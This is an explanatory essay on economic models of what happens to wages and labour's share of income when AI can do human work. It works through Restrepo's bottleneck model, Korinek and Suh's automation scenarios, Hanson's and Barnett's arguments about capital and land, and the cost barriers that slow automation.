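Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, judging and perhaps academic economics as examples.

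In the long run, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these tasks, the rest of the economy would grow around a fixed amount of it, and its value would climb until it was worth using compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output then becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and A is what one unit of compute adds to output. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H / (Q + H). The table sets A at $1 and H at 100.

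| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Output grows 50-fold, but pay doesn't change. In the bottom row, if half the workforce quit, output would fall by only 0.5 per cent, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

Some supplementary work may stay with people alone, but it pays less than the ceiling. If it paid more, someone would automate it. In Restrepo's account, this work stays with people because so many are already available to do it that automating it isn't worth the compute.

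A very rough estimate puts this 8 to 13 years away. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains would do about 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10²² at full speed. Matching the brains would take 2,000 to 200,000 times that capacity, and the estimate assumes capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports. Brain operations may be a poor guide to α, though, since AI already does some work with far less computing than a brain and can't do other work at all.

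Restrepo also proves that total wages in an AGI economy never fall below their level in an economy with no compute, which is a different baseline from today's economy. The proof considers a small cross-section of the workforce that could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, an efficient economy would already have sent them. Particular groups can still lose, because the proof covers only total wages.

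### Wages can rise for years and then fall

The choice of starting point matters because partial automation can raise pay well above what it would be with either no automation or full automation. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine would need. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. Doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

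The table applies their equations to an economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where machines and people are equally productive at any task both can do.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
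| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Later, too many people compete for the tasks that remain. Once machines can do about 91 per cent of tasks, some people go back to work that machines also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

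The wage falls by nearly 80 per cent from its peak but never below where it began, so Restrepo's guarantee holds throughout. That would be little comfort to anyone who started work at the wage in the 70 per cent row. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" if the economy starts out partly automated, as today's is, and note that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

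The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and new capital makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between the two. If some tasks always remain out of reach, the parameter values in their simulations imply these long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
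| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| Over 18% | None, after wages fall to what a machine earns |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them, because investors can't build capital quickly enough to keep up. The exact percentages depend on the chosen parameters and aren't forecasts.

If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where machines reach the limit in five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse quickly but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital. In an earlier model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), only capitalists and skilled workers save. Real wages also fall and later rise, but the recovery "can easily take generations".

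A shortage of compute would slow the fall. When AI first becomes able to do a set of tasks, there may be too little compute to do them all, so people keep doing some. In Korinek and Suh's version of this case, pay equals the return on compute and declines as firms add more. Once firms have enough compute to do all of these tasks, further investment in compute raises wages again because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Compute eventually earns no more than other capital. Restrepo finds a similar contrast between transitions limited by compute, in which pay adjusts gradually and total wages rise, and transitions limited by AI's abilities, in which a group's pay can drop overnight when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

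### Too few factories or too little land

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, found that wages could keep falling for as long as computers kept getting cheaper. Once machines can substitute for people,

yearly wage = P × (interest rate + yearly rate at which P falls)

where P is the price of a machine that does one person's work. The machine's owner has to earn interest on the purchase and make up for the machine's loss of value. Suppose the machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the price halves every two years, a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year. The wage is then about $40,000. Two years later it is $20,000, and after ten years it is $1,250.

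Pay falls this far because machine workers multiply faster than the factories, roads and other equipment they use, so each worker adds less. Restrepo's model doesn't have this effect because it has no separate stock of factories. In Hanson's main numerical example, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent. People who own a steady share of its capital therefore get much richer, even though their pay disappears.

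Barnett thinks the same thing could happen soon after AGI arrives, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. But AI could also help to build railways. Barnett's long-run argument therefore relies on resources that investment can't expand, such as land and energy:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI makes the labour force 1,000 times as large.

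| What grows 1,000-fold | Pay per worker | Rent per unit of land |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% of its old level | 63 times its old level |
| Labour and capital | 50% of its old level | 501 times its old level |

In the second row, pay only halves when measured in goods generally, but an hour's work buys a thousandth as much land. Food and housing need land, so pay could fall below subsistence even if it still bought plenty of other things. Technology that doubled all output would restore pay in goods but also double rents. A worker would gain more from technology that grew food on less land.

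In an economy with only human workers, wages below subsistence would eventually reduce the population, and pay would recover. AI workers cost less to sustain than people do, so this correction wouldn't happen. The fixed resource can lower wages without being a large part of the economy. Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10 per cent of income to their slow-automation scenario, in which wages would otherwise rise indefinitely. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25, people earn only what machines do.

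Faster research could hold this off. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does science, and technology raises everyone's pay. Technology's growth rate is that of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 30 per cent a year and β were 3, pay would grow by about 10 per cent a year even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

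Barnett accepts that innovation could keep wages up for many years but argues that it must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year estimate, since Barnett thinks we are still far from those limits. A crash that soon would more likely come from a shortage of factories and other equipment.

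Low wages wouldn't necessarily make people poor. If wages were $60 and land rents $10 at the start of the example, then in the second row people's wages would fall to $30 and rents would rise to about $5,000. People as a group would be far richer if they still owned the land, but someone who owned no land would have only their share of the $30.

### What could keep pay high?

People may keep a task that is a bottleneck for everything else. This is why wages peak in Korinek and Suh's model while people still do 30 per cent of tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea to physical work, which can be hard for machines even when it is easy for people. If AI can never do some essential physical task, people keep work however much compute there is. If total compute has an upper limit, people keep work even when AI can do the task, as long as AI's cost of doing it is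 high enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real bottleneck will be human verification of AI's work, along with deciding what AI should do and taking legal responsibility for it.

Bottleneck work pays well only if few people can do it relative to how much the economy needs. If everyone who loses a job can move into checking AI's output, they will bid down the pay, as in the 90 per cent row of the table. If only a few have the skill, they could earn a great deal while most workers earn what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Korinek and Suh find that this highly paid group can keep shrinking as machines improve.

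High pay also gives firms a reason to automate the bottleneck. Expensive inference would help workers most here. If AI needed $500 of compute to check as much work as a person checks in an hour, checkers' pay could rise to $500 an hour before employers switched to AI.

People may also want some services specifically from other people. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, names the "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for.

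Hanson shows how much this could matter. If customers always spend a fixed share of their income on services that only people can provide,

wage = share × output / number of workers

In Hanson's example, workers' share of output falls from 25 to 5 per cent as machines take other jobs, and output doubles every 27 months. If the number of workers stayed the same, pay would return to its old level once output had grown fivefold, after a little over five years, and would then keep rising with the economy.

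Hanson's result depends on customers insisting on a person no matter how cheap the alternative becomes. If they would instead pay at most three times as much for a letter written by a person, then with compute at $10 a compute-hour the ceiling would be $3 instead of $1, and it would still fall with the price of compute. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough gap in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

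Governments could reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" if society keeps people in them after machines can do them. In their simulation, holding back automation keeps wages growing, but the economy gives up a growing share of what it could have produced, eventually almost all of it. They expect some of these jobs to be hard to protect, for example if AI judges prove to be much fairer than human ones.

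Pay can also be high when labour's share of income is tiny, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out. People and machines must be imperfect substitutes for this to happen, with machines able to produce without people but people still adding something different. Suppose output is K + 2√(K × L), where K is capital and L is labour, fixed at one unit. With 100 units of capital, the wage is 10 and labour's share is 8 per cent. With 10,000 units, the wage is 100 and the share is 1 per cent. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that compute can replace human work exactly, at some finite cost.

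Cheaper goods protect workers from falling pay only if the things they can't do without get cheaper too. Suppose compute becomes 100 times cheaper and the letter-writer's pay falls from $100 to $1 an hour. If everything the writer buys also becomes 100 times cheaper, the writer is no worse off. But if half of the original spending went on rent and other things whose prices stay the same, what used to cost $100 now costs $50.50, and an hour's pay buys about 2 per cent of what it did before.

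Wages are also only one source of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly because people earn money from investments. Their company aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this view. People without investments would benefit little unless someone shared the gains with them.

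### How long does a cost barrier last?

Suppose AI can do a job but costs 100 times as much as a person. If its cost falls by a factor of f each year and the wage stays the same, the two cost the same after

years = ln(cost ratio) / ln(f)

The table gives the number of years for several starting points. A factor of 1.4 is roughly what cheaper chips contribute without better models or software, and 13 is Roodman's estimate for reaching a fixed test score.

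| AI's cost relative to a person's | f = 1.4 | f = 2 | f = 5 | f = 10 | f = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 13.7 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 20.5 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 41.1 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

If prices fall 5 to 10 times a year, a hundredfold barrier lasts two to three years, and a thousandfold barrier lasts only about a year longer. The rate of decline matters more than the size of the barrier, but it is uncertain. Zhu's estimates are near the twofold column, and if the price of a completed task has stopped falling, as Zhu suggests, the barrier would remain.

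Thompson and colleagues expect some barriers to last much longer. They cite Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, in which human labour stays cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. By the formula, for a barrier to last 20 years at that rate, automation must start at about a million times the cost of a person. Such a high starting cost is much less plausible for a general model that businesses rent by the token.

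They also point out that progress in conventional processors has slowed. Performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. If AI chips and software slowed down as much, the table's faster columns would be far too optimistic. But ARC-AGI-2, their example of a test that might need vastly more compute, is out of date. They noted in 2025 that the best AI score on it was 16 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for an average person, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90 per cent.

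Once AI costs no more than a worker, further falls in its cost lower the ceiling on pay. Suppose a job pays $100 an hour and AI can do an hour's work for $10,000. If AI's cost falls fivefold each year, it reaches $100 after 2.9 years, $20 a year later and $4 a year after that. If the cost halves each year, it takes nearly seven years to reach $100 and another year to reach $50. Workers would then have to accept less, find customers who want a person, or move to work that AI still can't do or does only at great expense.
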